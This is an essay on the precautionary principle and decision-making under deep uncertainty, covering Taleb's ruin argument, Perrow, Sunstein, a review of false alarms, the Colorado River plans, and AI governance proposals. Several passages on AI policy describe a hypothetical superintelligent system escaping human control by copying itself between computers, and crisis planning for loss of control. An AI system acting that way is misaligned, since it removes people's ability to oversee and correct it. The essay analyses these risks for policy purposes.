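Each gamble with a small chance of ruin looks reasonable by itself, and whatever justified the first one also justifies the next. Taleb and colleagues conclude that a society that keeps taking such gambles will eventually be ruined, so it should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable.

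The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the risk staying the same in every round. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent and people learn enough from each round to halve it for the next, the total risk never exceeds 0.2 per cent.

The argument also depends on the rounds being independent. If farmers introduce 1,000 new crops, and each has its own separate 0.1 per cent chance of causing ruin, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. If instead there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the method used to create all of them has a fatal flaw, and otherwise none of them can cause ruin, the total is 0.1 per cent however many crops farmers plant. Someone who assessed a single crop would give the same figure in both cases. Past success is also more reassuring in the second case, at least if the flaw would show up quickly. Taleb and colleagues compare this kind of reassurance to trusting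 a revolver because it did not fire last time, but the comparison is fair only if each crop carries its own separate risk.

Another argument for precaution applies even to a risk taken only once. Its proponents treat the harm of ruin as infinite because ruin is permanent, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. This reasoning has the same problem as Pascal's mugging. It also gives no guidance when every option carries some chance of ruin, since every option then has infinite expected harm.

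A natural fix is to choose the option with the lowest total chance of ruin, but that can favour a dangerous technology. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin every year from pandemics and nuclear war, and an invention would halve that chance but carry a one-time 0.5 per cent risk of ruin. Over any period longer than about ten years, the invention would lower the total risk. This comparison requires probabilities, which the argument that ruin is infinitely bad was supposed to avoid.

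### Harm that spreads

Taleb and colleagues decide where to apply their rule by asking whether damage would stay local or spread through the whole system. They think scientists can tell this from how the system is connected, without knowing what might set off a disaster. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, data from two calm decades did not show how much banks had come to depend on one another.

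This test leads them to accept nuclear power in small amounts, because a reactor accident can devastate a region but not the planet, and engineers have studied the danger extensively. They reject genetically modified (GM) crops because modified plants can breed with wild ones, after which nobody can separate them. In 2014, GM varieties made up almost 90 per cent of American maize and 94 per cent of soybeans. Traditional breeders change plants slowly and in one place at a time, so a bad variety tends to die out before it spreads, whereas moving a gene from a fish to a tomato skips this gradual local testing.

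The contrast with traditional breeding is weaker than it looks. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize harvest because most farmers had planted conventionally bred varieties with the same inherited weakness. Taleb and colleagues say that planting one variety everywhere is dangerous in itself and that genetic engineering increases the danger. But a crop that spreads widely can ruin the food supply only if it also does serious damage, and they give no specific reason to expect damage on that scale. They reply that the limits of present knowledge are the reason for caution.

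The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more mechanical account of why complex systems fail. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which arose from a series of unremarkable failures. A valve stuck open, but a misleading light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. Thinking the reactor held too much water, they cut the flow of emergency coolant. Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways operators cannot follow and are so tightly coupled that one failure triggers the next before anyone can step in. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the design, even if they are rare. Additional safety devices may not help, since each adds parts that can interact in unexpected ways.

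A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a cancelled lecture in one department does not stop work in another. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because they are both complex and tightly coupled and can kill on an enormous scale. He wanted to keep air travel and chemical plants but make them safer. He was therefore stricter about reactors than Taleb and colleagues.

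Researchers at Berkeley disputed Perrow's pessimism after studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where crews run hazardous, tightly coupled operations with very few serious accidents. They credited constant training and close attention to small errors. Their findings are good evidence that organisation matters, but those crews learn from frequent near misses, and a society can't learn to avoid extinction by going through it. Perrow's theory has a different weakness as a guide to policy, because an accident that is bound to happen eventually may be ten years away or ten thousand.

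### Versions of the principle

Governments adopted a much milder rule at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration covers threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, and states that "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective protection. This rules out one reason for delay but doesn't require any particular measure, and a government could still decline to act because a measure cost too much. Taleb and colleagues, by contrast, place the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed.

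The philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out in 2006 when it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He adapted his conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice:

1. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

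Suppose a town with clean, affordable water could switch to a cheaper chemical treatment whose long-term effects nobody has studied. If a known mechanism could make the treatment poisonous, the town meets all four conditions and should keep its present supply. If the present supply were already making people ill, the second condition would not be met, and Gardiner's rule would not apply.

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), focuses on whether a precaution is proportionate to the threat. He requires consistency: the standard of evidence used to justify a precaution must not also justify rejecting it. If a plausible danger is enough to ban a pesticide, then a plausible resurgence of malaria is enough to rule out the ban. Among the precautions that pass this test, he favours those that cost less. These requirements make his rule stricter than "better safe than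 sorry", but less likely to rule out the precautions it recommends.

### Danger on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including inaction. Strict testing of medicines protects patients from harmful drugs, but it also leaves some to die while they wait for good ones. A rule against creating any serious risk would forbid both strict and lax testing. He thought people overlook this because they notice vivid new dangers more than familiar ones and assume that nature is benign.

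Taleb and colleagues answer that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. Someone who crosses a road risks one life, and the error does not spread to everybody else. They say they rely on nature's long record of survival and do not assume that nature is kind. Only survivors could compile that record, as with Alexander's list of inventions. Taleb and colleagues also warn that elaborate interventions to prevent a disaster may create new dangers, and they prefer to stop the activity that causes the threat.

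This reply works where stopping is fairly safe, but it is much less helpful where stopping might bring ruin or where a new technology protects against another disaster. Sunstein accepted a narrower rule against catastrophe for cases where the worst outcomes are extreme and nobody can assign probabilities to them. His objection is therefore stronger against a general duty to avoid risk than against the restricted rule that Taleb and colleagues defend.

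In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson raised a different problem. If the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies a ban, people can block anything by inventing a disaster. For example, cutting carbon emissions might cause economic hardship, which might cause political unrest, which might end in nuclear war. A rule that forbids emissions because they could be catastrophic would also forbid cutting them.

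Gardiner requires outcomes to be realistic in order to exclude such stories, and Steel similarly requires a scientifically plausible threat. Taleb and colleagues reject the charge that they would have to plan for the Loch Ness monster, partly because a real monster could do harm only in Loch Ness. That reason does not apply to Manson's nuclear war. To exclude the war, someone has to judge that the chain of events leading to it is too unlikely, which is a rough estimate of probability.

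Defenders of precaution can accept this. It is easier to separate credible dangers from fanciful ones than to say whether a danger has a probability of 0.1 or 1 per cent. However, the case for precaution then depends heavily on a crude division, which has the same drawback as a cut-off for tiny probabilities.

### What caution costs

The benefits a society gives up are less visible than the accidents it avoids. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, suggests that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution from other fuels. This matters even to someone who thinks reactors are dangerous, because their danger has to be compared with that of the power stations people built instead.

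Golden rice has become the central case in the dispute over GM crops. Scientists modified it to supply a precursor of vitamin A, because vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that delays in approving it had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over a decade. Precaution caused some of the delay, but breeders also struggled to produce varieties with good yields. Taleb and colleagues point to alternatives such as adding vitamins to ordinary food. They compare using famine to argue for GM crops to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad policy, including the use of more than 40 per cent of American maize to make ethanol.

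The alternatives are a good reason to ask how much the rice would add, but they help only the children they reach. The comparison with Russian roulette also assumes the danger that is in dispute, because a player knows there is a bullet in the gun. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no persuasive evidence that existing GM foods were less safe to eat than conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues could correctly reply that such studies cannot rule out a rare global disaster, but no feasible study could, so their standard amounts to an indefinite ban.

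### A review of false alarms

If regulators often restricted harmless things, that would be a practical argument against precaution even if its logic were sound. For their chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Hansen and Tickner looked for such mistakes. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They then checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies or, if there were none, reviews by national agencies and journals.

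The reviewers counted a case as a regulatory false alarm if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (67 per cent or more) that the activity did not pose that risk.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated the activity | 11 | Fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
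| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other false alarms concerned irradiated food, a maize disease and swine flu. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at an American army base, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. One in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people developed a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million others. The programme cost over $100 million, and the lawsuits probably cost about as much again. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible because the 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger became clearer, but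 his committee barely discussed this option.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They confirmed only four of 88 alleged false alarms, which is useful evidence against critics who cite long lists of baseless scares. But four out of 88 is not the rate at which precaution fails, because they started from complaints, most of which came from a few critics, and did not sample all precautionary rules. Each time a critic wrongly dismisses a real danger, the list grows and the proportion of confirmed false alarms falls, even though regulators have become no more accurate.

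The share of false alarms also depends heavily on the uncertain cases. If we leave out the cases that nobody regulated, those that involved other risks and the trade-offs, 64 remain. Of these, between 6 per cent and 56 per cent were false alarms, the lower figure if every uncertain danger turns out to be real and the higher if none does.

Even a correct classification would not show that a rule was worth its cost. The reviewers count acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although most American forests showed no known harm. They exclude the MMR scare because no regulator restricted the vaccine, even though fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their publisher was not neutral, since the same report called for precaution over GM crops in a passage that The Nature Institute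 reproduces.

None of the four mistakes came close to ending civilisation, so the review is better evidence about ordinary regulation than about ruin. Two of them, the mass vaccination and a government decision to plant more maize, were the kind of intervention that Taleb and colleagues distrust.

### A prohibition until safety is shown

The most prominent recent demand for precaution is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the signatories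 range from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement now has more than 71,000 signatures.

A superintelligent system that escaped control would meet the test for global ruin, since it could copy itself between connected computers and the damage might be irreversible. The arithmetic of repeated risk is harder to apply. If companies released 200 advanced models, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing ruin, the chance that at least one caused ruin would be about 18 per cent. But the models share training methods, so their risks are not independent, and the safety of one model is weak evidence that a much more capable one will be safe. The statement avoids this difficulty by targeting a level of ability, and the organisers welcome AI tools below that level.

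Gardiner argues for considering only the worst cases when certain conditions hold, the first of which is that reliable probabilities are missing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they are missing for extinction from AI, but treat this as a reason against restrictions.

His second condition is the most problematic. Winter and Bullock accept in theory that an infinite loss outweighs a finite gain, but doubt that the risks of advanced AI are any "more infinite" than its benefits, because AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. A supporter of the ban can reply that weaker AI might provide much of that protection. Whether humanity can do without the gains from superintelligence depends on how much protection weaker AI would provide, which nobody knows.

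The ban may also fail Steel's test of consistency if enforcing it would be dangerous. The AI policy analyst Dean Ball objects that a worldwide ban would need a global body with almost unchecked power. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and signatory who reports the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thinks there are options between such a body and a race to build superintelligence. Other defenders note that governments already ban dangerous technologies without centralising power. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar point in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, citing chemical weapons. That precedent shows that a ban need not lead to tyranny, but it is less encouraging about enforcement, since several states have used chemical weapons despite the ban. Winter and Bullock share Cowen's worry that authoritarian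 states would continue despite a ban.

Supporters therefore want an international ban. In Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI argues that no method is in sight for controlling AI much smarter than people. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, from September 2026, he wrote that merely slowing down would do nothing about the danger. That is too strong, since researchers could use the extra time to look for a method of control. He also reported that the British MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill on 8 September to ban superintelligence in Britain and commit the country to seeking a worldwide agreement.

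Many countries outlawed human cloning before anyone had done it, which answers a critic of Miotti's treaty proposal who argued in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that nobody can ban something that does not exist. A ban that came after an irreversible disaster would also be useless. Deciding when such a ban should end is harder. Ball told his critics that a permanent ban would have troubled him less than one that lasts until scientists show superintelligence to be safe, because he could not see how existing research would continue in the meantime. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the proposal, describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for an acceptably low risk.

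*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests one way to make such a condition more precise. Whoever approves a powerful AI system would have to show that they can explain and predict its behaviour, and record what they do not understand. The researchers have devised tests of this understanding but have not yet given them to any decision-maker.

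The start of the ban is just as hard to define. Mowshowitz interprets the statement as forbidding any project with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence, while allowing ordinary AI development. To enforce that, officials would have to estimate the chance for each project without any past cases to base the estimates on.

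## The case for policies that work across many futures

Some policy analysts look for a policy that would turn out acceptably whichever forecast proved right. They try to do without a probability of disaster for as long as possible, whereas a Bayesian starts from one and officials enforcing a ban on superintelligence would need one for every project. The analysts can accept that nobody can assess the risk and still deny that this favours doing nothing, because doing nothing is one of the policies they test.

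### Testing a plan until it fails

The approach grew out of a dispute at RAND about computer simulations of combat. In April 1982 Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands, and a British fleet set sail a few days later. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and there were two months before the fighting. Analysts who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models gave insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what insight from a model was worth if nobody trusted the model to predict.

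It can be worth a good deal to someone who has to choose a fleet. A model that cannot forecast a battle may still reveal that ships without good missile defences lose most of the battles it simulates. The method that RAND developed from this idea is called robust decision making. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions, not better predictions. It has five steps:

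1. The people involved list what they cannot control, what they could do, how they would measure success, and which model connects actions to results.
2. Analysts run every option through the model in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions in which an option fails. For a reservoir, they might find that most failures occur when the river shrinks by a fifth while demand grows.
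4. They compare what each option would sacrifice, such as higher water bills in return for fewer shortages.
5. They repair the weak points and test again. The repair is often a rule for changing course, with a signpost to watch, such as a falling water level, and an action to take when it appears.

In an early study, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments should add subsidies for clean technology to a carbon tax. They simulated an economy in which firms chose between dirtier and cleaner energy sources and learned from one another's experience. The model had 30 uncertain settings. A search program picked 1,611 varied combinations of these settings that all reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000, yet the emissions they projected for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

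A tax alone did best when new technologies spread easily and climate damage was small. In most other futures, combining the tax with subsidies did better. Adding subsidies where the tax alone would have been enough cost much less than leaving them out where firms needed them. The researchers then used a program to search for futures that would overturn this conclusion, and found none.

That is a tougher test than a single forecast, but the program could search only the futures the model allowed. The researchers had assumed that no technology would spread faster than the fastest on record. This was a sensible limit for energy, but a similar limit in a study of catastrophes could exclude the cases that matter.

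### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. Drought has drawn down its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, since 2000, and the rules for running them expire in 2026. The seven American states that share the river could not agree on long-term replacements. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, tested its own options in *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026).

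The Bureau of Reclamation has paid for research on predicting the river's flow since 2004, with limited success. In an appendix to its January draft, it explained that nobody knows how fast the river will dry, and that scientists disagree on how to assign probabilities to its future flow. The agency's earlier plans relied on probabilities anyway, and it now thinks those figures understated the danger and helped leave the reservoirs poorly protected.

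This time the Bureau of Reclamation's analysts ran each option through 400 futures. *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (Bureau of Reclamation, 2026), another appendix to the draft, sets out two questions about each option: in how wide a range of futures it meets its goals, and which river flows make it fail. One goal is to keep Lake Powell's surface more than 3,500 feet above sea level. If the surface falls to 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam can no longer generate electricity and may not reliably release enough water downstream.

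The options differ most in how much water they would withhold from users in the lower basin. If the government adopted no new rules, the largest yearly cut would be 0.6 million acre-feet, or about 0.7 cubic kilometres. The other options allow cuts of 1.48 to 4 million acre-feet. Arizona, California and Nevada normally share 7.5 million.

No option did best on every measure, because water kept in a reservoir cannot also reach a farm. Several options could balance storage and deliveries if the river recovered. The average flow from 2016 to 2025 was 12.1 million acre-feet a year. In futures where it fell below 10 million, even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs. The analysis therefore identified a danger that none of the options could reliably prevent. Planners need to know about this danger, but a search for the most robust option can obscure it.

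The tests also suggested ways to improve the weaker options. The climate researcher Brad Udall told Sentinel Colorado that one of them would perform much like the stronger ones if its largest cut rose from 2.1 million acre-feet to 3 or 4 million. The agency's preferred plan is adaptive. It sets ten-year limits within which officials would write new operating rules about every two years, and it calls for consultations on further action if either lake is about to fall too low.

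Advocates of robust decision making hope that people who disagree about the future can still agree on what to do. Four years of talks over the Colorado River did not produce such an agreement. Knowing which river flows would make a plan fail does not settle who should go without water.

### Three options and three futures

Even after the tests, the choice of policy depends on what "robust" means. Suppose a government faces a new technology that could prove harmless, moderately harmful or catastrophic. It can carry on as before, prepare for trouble or restrict the technology. The table shows invented losses in arbitrary units. An option's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss from the best option in that future.

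| Option | Harmless | Moderate | Catastrophic | Worst loss | Largest regret | Expected loss if 99% harmless, 1% catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 30 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 1 |
| Prepare | 5 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 5.55 |
| Restrict | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Three governments can agree about every number in the first three columns and still choose differently. One that minimises its worst loss will restrict the technology. One that minimises its largest regret will prepare, because preparing is never more than 20 worse than the best choice. One that minimises expected loss and is 99 per cent sure that the technology is harmless will carry on.

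Under the least-regret rule, adding an option that the government will not use can change which policy it should choose. Suppose there were a fourth option, a total shutdown, with a loss of 100 in the harmless and moderate futures and 0 in the catastrophic one. The lowest possible loss in the catastrophic future would fall from 40 to 0, so the largest regret from preparing would rise from 20 to 60, while the largest regret from restricting would stay at 40. The government should then restrict the technology instead of preparing.

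Comparing expected values avoids this problem but requires probabilities. Preparing has a higher expected value than carrying on if the chance of catastrophe exceeds one in nine, assuming that the technology is otherwise harmless. Restricting beats preparing only if catastrophe is much more likely than not. So a government that could not name a probability might still be confident that it was between 11 and 60 per cent, which would be enough to choose preparing.

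### Ranges of probability

People who think this way have what philosophers call imprecise probabilities. They describe their uncertainty with a range or, more exactly, a set of probability assignments. An example is Ellsberg's player who would buy a ticket on red for $45 but would not sell one for less than $55.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for choosing with such a set. For each option, calculate the expected loss under every probability assignment in the set and note the highest result. Then choose the option for which that result is lowest:

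$$\min_{a}\;\max_{p\in C}\;\sum_j p_j\,L(a,j),$$

where $a$ is an option, $C$ is the set of probability assignments, and $L(a,j)$ is the loss from option $a$ in future $j$. Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened one of the usual axioms of rational choice, added another that expresses a dislike of unknown odds, and proved that anyone who obeys the new list chooses as if by this rule.

Judging each bet by its worst case explains the preferences that Ellsberg found. If a player thinks the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is between 40 and 60 per cent, a bet on either colour there has at worst a 40 per cent chance of winning. He therefore prefers the known urn, where the chance is 50 per cent.

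In the example of the new technology, suppose everyone agrees that the moderate future has a 10 per cent chance, while estimates for the catastrophic one run from 1 to 20 per cent. The highest expected loss is 23 for carrying on, 16.5 for preparing and 40 for restricting, so the rule selects preparing. It would select carrying on if the top of the range were below about 5.6 per cent, and restricting if it were above about 63 per cent. With no limit on the probabilities, the rule becomes the worst-case rule.

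The rule therefore works despite a lot of disagreement, as long as everyone accepts roughly the same upper limit. This is an advantage over a single number, but the whole decision now depends on one end of the range, usually the end people know least about. The sceptics and the worried forecasters whom Rosenberg and colleagues brought together might give ranges that don't overlap.

### Counting futures

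A list of futures can imply a judgement about how likely they are, even if it gives no probabilities. In the table, each option is best in exactly one future. If an analyst splits the catastrophic future into eight versions, according to what goes wrong, restricting becomes the best option in eight futures out of ten. If she splits the harmless future instead, carrying on is best in the most futures, though nothing about the technology has changed. A policy that succeeds in 80 per cent of the simulated futures does not have an 80 per cent chance of success unless the futures are equally likely, but many readers will assume it does.

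The choice of futures is also open to dispute. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reports complaints that the draft's estimates of river flow did not account enough for scarcity caused by climate change. The agency partly addresses this problem by reporting results separately for wet and dry futures. A reader who expects a drier river can then look at the results for dry futures, which a single combined score would not allow.

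The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examined robust satisficing in *Tough Enough?* (2022). The rule is to choose a policy that does well enough across a wide range of futures instead of seeking the best expected result. They asked whether it sounds sensible only because people assume, without saying so, that a policy that works in more futures is more likely to work. If so, the rule relies on the probabilities that its supporters say they lack.

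Mogensen and Thorstad also asked why a decision-maker who cares about robustness should settle for a policy that does "well enough" instead of looking for the most robust one. Part of their answer draws on voting theory. Each future can be treated as a voter who approves of every policy that would be acceptable if that future came true, and the policy with the most approvals wins. This gives the rule a respectable rationale, but the count doesn't reflect how bad an unacceptable outcome is, so a future in which a policy narrowly misses its target counts as much against the policy as one in which everybody dies.

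The threshold for "acceptable" matters as well. If losses of up to 40 are acceptable in the example, restricting passes in all three futures and the other options each pass in two. If the threshold is 10, preparing passes in two futures, carrying on passes in one and restricting passes in none. Robust decision making works best when something outside the analysis fixes the threshold, such as the height of a dam's intake pipes. An acceptable outcome from advanced AI is much harder to define.

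### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar position on AI after rejecting probabilities of extinction as a basis for policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions proved wrong. Their central idea is resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. They want governments to act before anything goes wrong so that shocks cause less damage.

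| Measures | Examples | If AI became superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of society | A free press, fair labour markets | Would still help |
| Building knowledge and capacity | Research on risks, technical experts in government, transparency rules for developers | Would still help |
| Defending against known dangers | Early warning systems, reports of accidents, protection for whistleblowers | Would still help |
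| Spreading AI and control over it | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Might make it harder to control |

The first three groups of policies are close to what people with very different fears already want, but they still carry risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also want network defenders to adopt AI. This would help against human hackers, but if the AI systems themselves couldn't be trusted, it would give them access to the networks.

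Measures in the last group conflict with each other. Someone who fears a superintelligent system wants only a few developers, all closely supervised. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about terrorists, hackers and powerful companies, and want many defenders to have good tools. They reject a compromise because a measure halfway between the two might protect against neither danger. They advise spreading AI cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

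The advice to keep options open is hard to apply to open models. A government can cancel a subsidy or merge two regulators, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. By that standard, releasing a powerful model is a much bigger step than delaying it, because a delayed model can still be released next year.

### Restricting access to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers, export controls on chips and bans on open models. They think such policies would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They also think the attempt would be harmful, because if most software relied on a few approved models, a flaw in one would expose everybody, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

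The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's account of AI and jobs, but argues that dangers that surprise even the developers justify extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

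They compare controlling AI with controlling nuclear weapons, which has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Nuclear control was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimate that models anyone can obtain are at most a few months behind the best. To widen the gap, governments would have to control open models, internet access to companies' own models and perhaps the publication of research.

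Governments have overreached in this way before. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a dangerous export and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. The government later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Long before language models, security researchers had programs that found software flaws far faster than people could. These programs were free to download and mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems best.

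The last example is encouraging but may not carry over to AI. When a tool finds a flaw, a person still has to turn it into an attack, while an AI system might do both. Defenders also have to install the repair, which hospitals and small public agencies are often slow to do. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that these institutions are in real danger and that the change will not be smooth. For biological weapons, they rely on obstacles later in the process, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would also stop an attacker who never used AI.

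Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about timing is weaker than it first appears, because a delay of a few months could be very valuable if software companies used it to repair the flaws that a new model had found. They concede this, and think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. The two sides could therefore agree on short delays, but they disagree about long ones, which would require the intrusive controls that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. Their best point against Thompson is that anyone who wants such controls should say in advance where they would stop.

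They also acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds an economic reason: the benefits of being prepared are spread across society, but the costs fall on whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity. This is a problem for the case against restrictions, because if governments will not build resilience, the alternative to restricting AI is carrying on unprepared.

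### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", which means spending heavily on preparation while regulating lightly. Governments would avoid strict rules for now, but build the knowledge, staff and legal powers to impose good ones quickly. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, that such a technology will eventually need some government oversight, and that a competent regulator takes years to build.

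The measures are mostly about information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive test results to a government office. Independent auditors would check them, and employees who warned of serious dangers would have legal protection even if their employer had broken no law. Governments would test models themselves and share what they learned with allies.

Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update. A Californian bill of 2024, SB 1047, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. If the governor had not vetoed the bill, the legislature would have had to pass a new one to cover such models. Flexible rules give unelected officials more power, which Winter and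 Bullock would limit by narrowing what those officials may decide.

The proposal is "radical" in its budget. Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on such measures, and that a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify a programme a thousand times over. This expected-value argument omits how much the programme would help. In the earlier example, a $10 billion measure was weighed against a $50 trillion loss. If the measure has a 5 per cent chance of working, it must lower the probability of the loss by at least 0.4 percentage points when it does work to justify its cost. A larger potential loss would reduce that figure, but it would do the same for every rival proposal, including bans that Winter and Bullock oppose.

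Their case for inexpensive measures is much stronger. By their account, a proposed federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.1 per cent and someone who puts it at 20 per cent could both support that.

### Planning for an AI crisis

Most governments still plan by ranking dangers by likelihood and impact. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the resulting plans did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Britain's national risk assessment also leaves out new dangers that officials consider too unlikely or more than two years away.

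Mengesha and colleagues ask what a government would need to be able to do in four kinds of crisis: loss of control over an AI system, a seizure of power, and biological or cyber attacks that use AI. For each kind, they build scenarios from every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They then ask whether a given capability, such as shutting down a deployed model, would help in each scenario, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

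The researchers applied several decision rules to the results. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of them, which suggests that a government could begin before settling how cautious to be. The ranking changed when the researchers counted only capabilities that would decide the outcome, because the measures that help a little in almost every scenario are not the ones that would stop a disaster. Mobilising institutions would decide the outcome in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed system would do so in 32 per cent and came first.

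This is so far a demonstration rather than a finding. The team did the ratings themselves, covering 13 of 65 capabilities and rating none more than twice. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they favoured the more severe ones. They criticise an American planning exercise in which 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism, but admit that their own set leans towards rapid progress in AI.

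### When preparation comes too late

A water manager can watch Lake Mead fall for years and cut deliveries before it runs dry. Adaptive plans depend on this kind of early warning. If an AI system copied itself to other computers, people might have only hours to respond, and its makers might not notice at all.

Resilience also depends on someone surviving to recover. Mengesha thinks governments neglect the response to smaller failures, but he grants that prevention still dominates any calculation about existential risk. Past regimes for nuclear safety and disease control improved as people learned from accidents, which is a poor method when the first accident could kill everyone.

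In the table of losses, preparing had the smallest regret because it reduced the loss in the catastrophic future from 100 to 60. If the disaster moves too fast for the preparations to help much, that loss might be 90 instead. The largest regret from preparing would then be 50, compared with 40 from restricting. Restriction becomes the choice under the least-regret rule once the loss from preparing in the catastrophic future passes 80.

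Agreeing on the response beforehand would save some time. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies record what they would do in specified emergencies. Companies might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. He cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to stay below a dangerous threshold. When nobody knew exactly where the threshold was, contributions collapsed, even though the players understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate.

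A temporary halt to AI development could be one of the recorded responses, with a trigger that everyone had accepted in advance. The government would then have the power to restrict development while avoiding restrictions that turned out to be unnecessary. This is compatible with Winter and Bullock's view that strict regulation may become necessary if severe dangers appear. But the trigger has to come early enough for a halt to work. Relying on it therefore requires estimating how likely a disaster is to give enough warning, and the method was meant to avoid such estimates.

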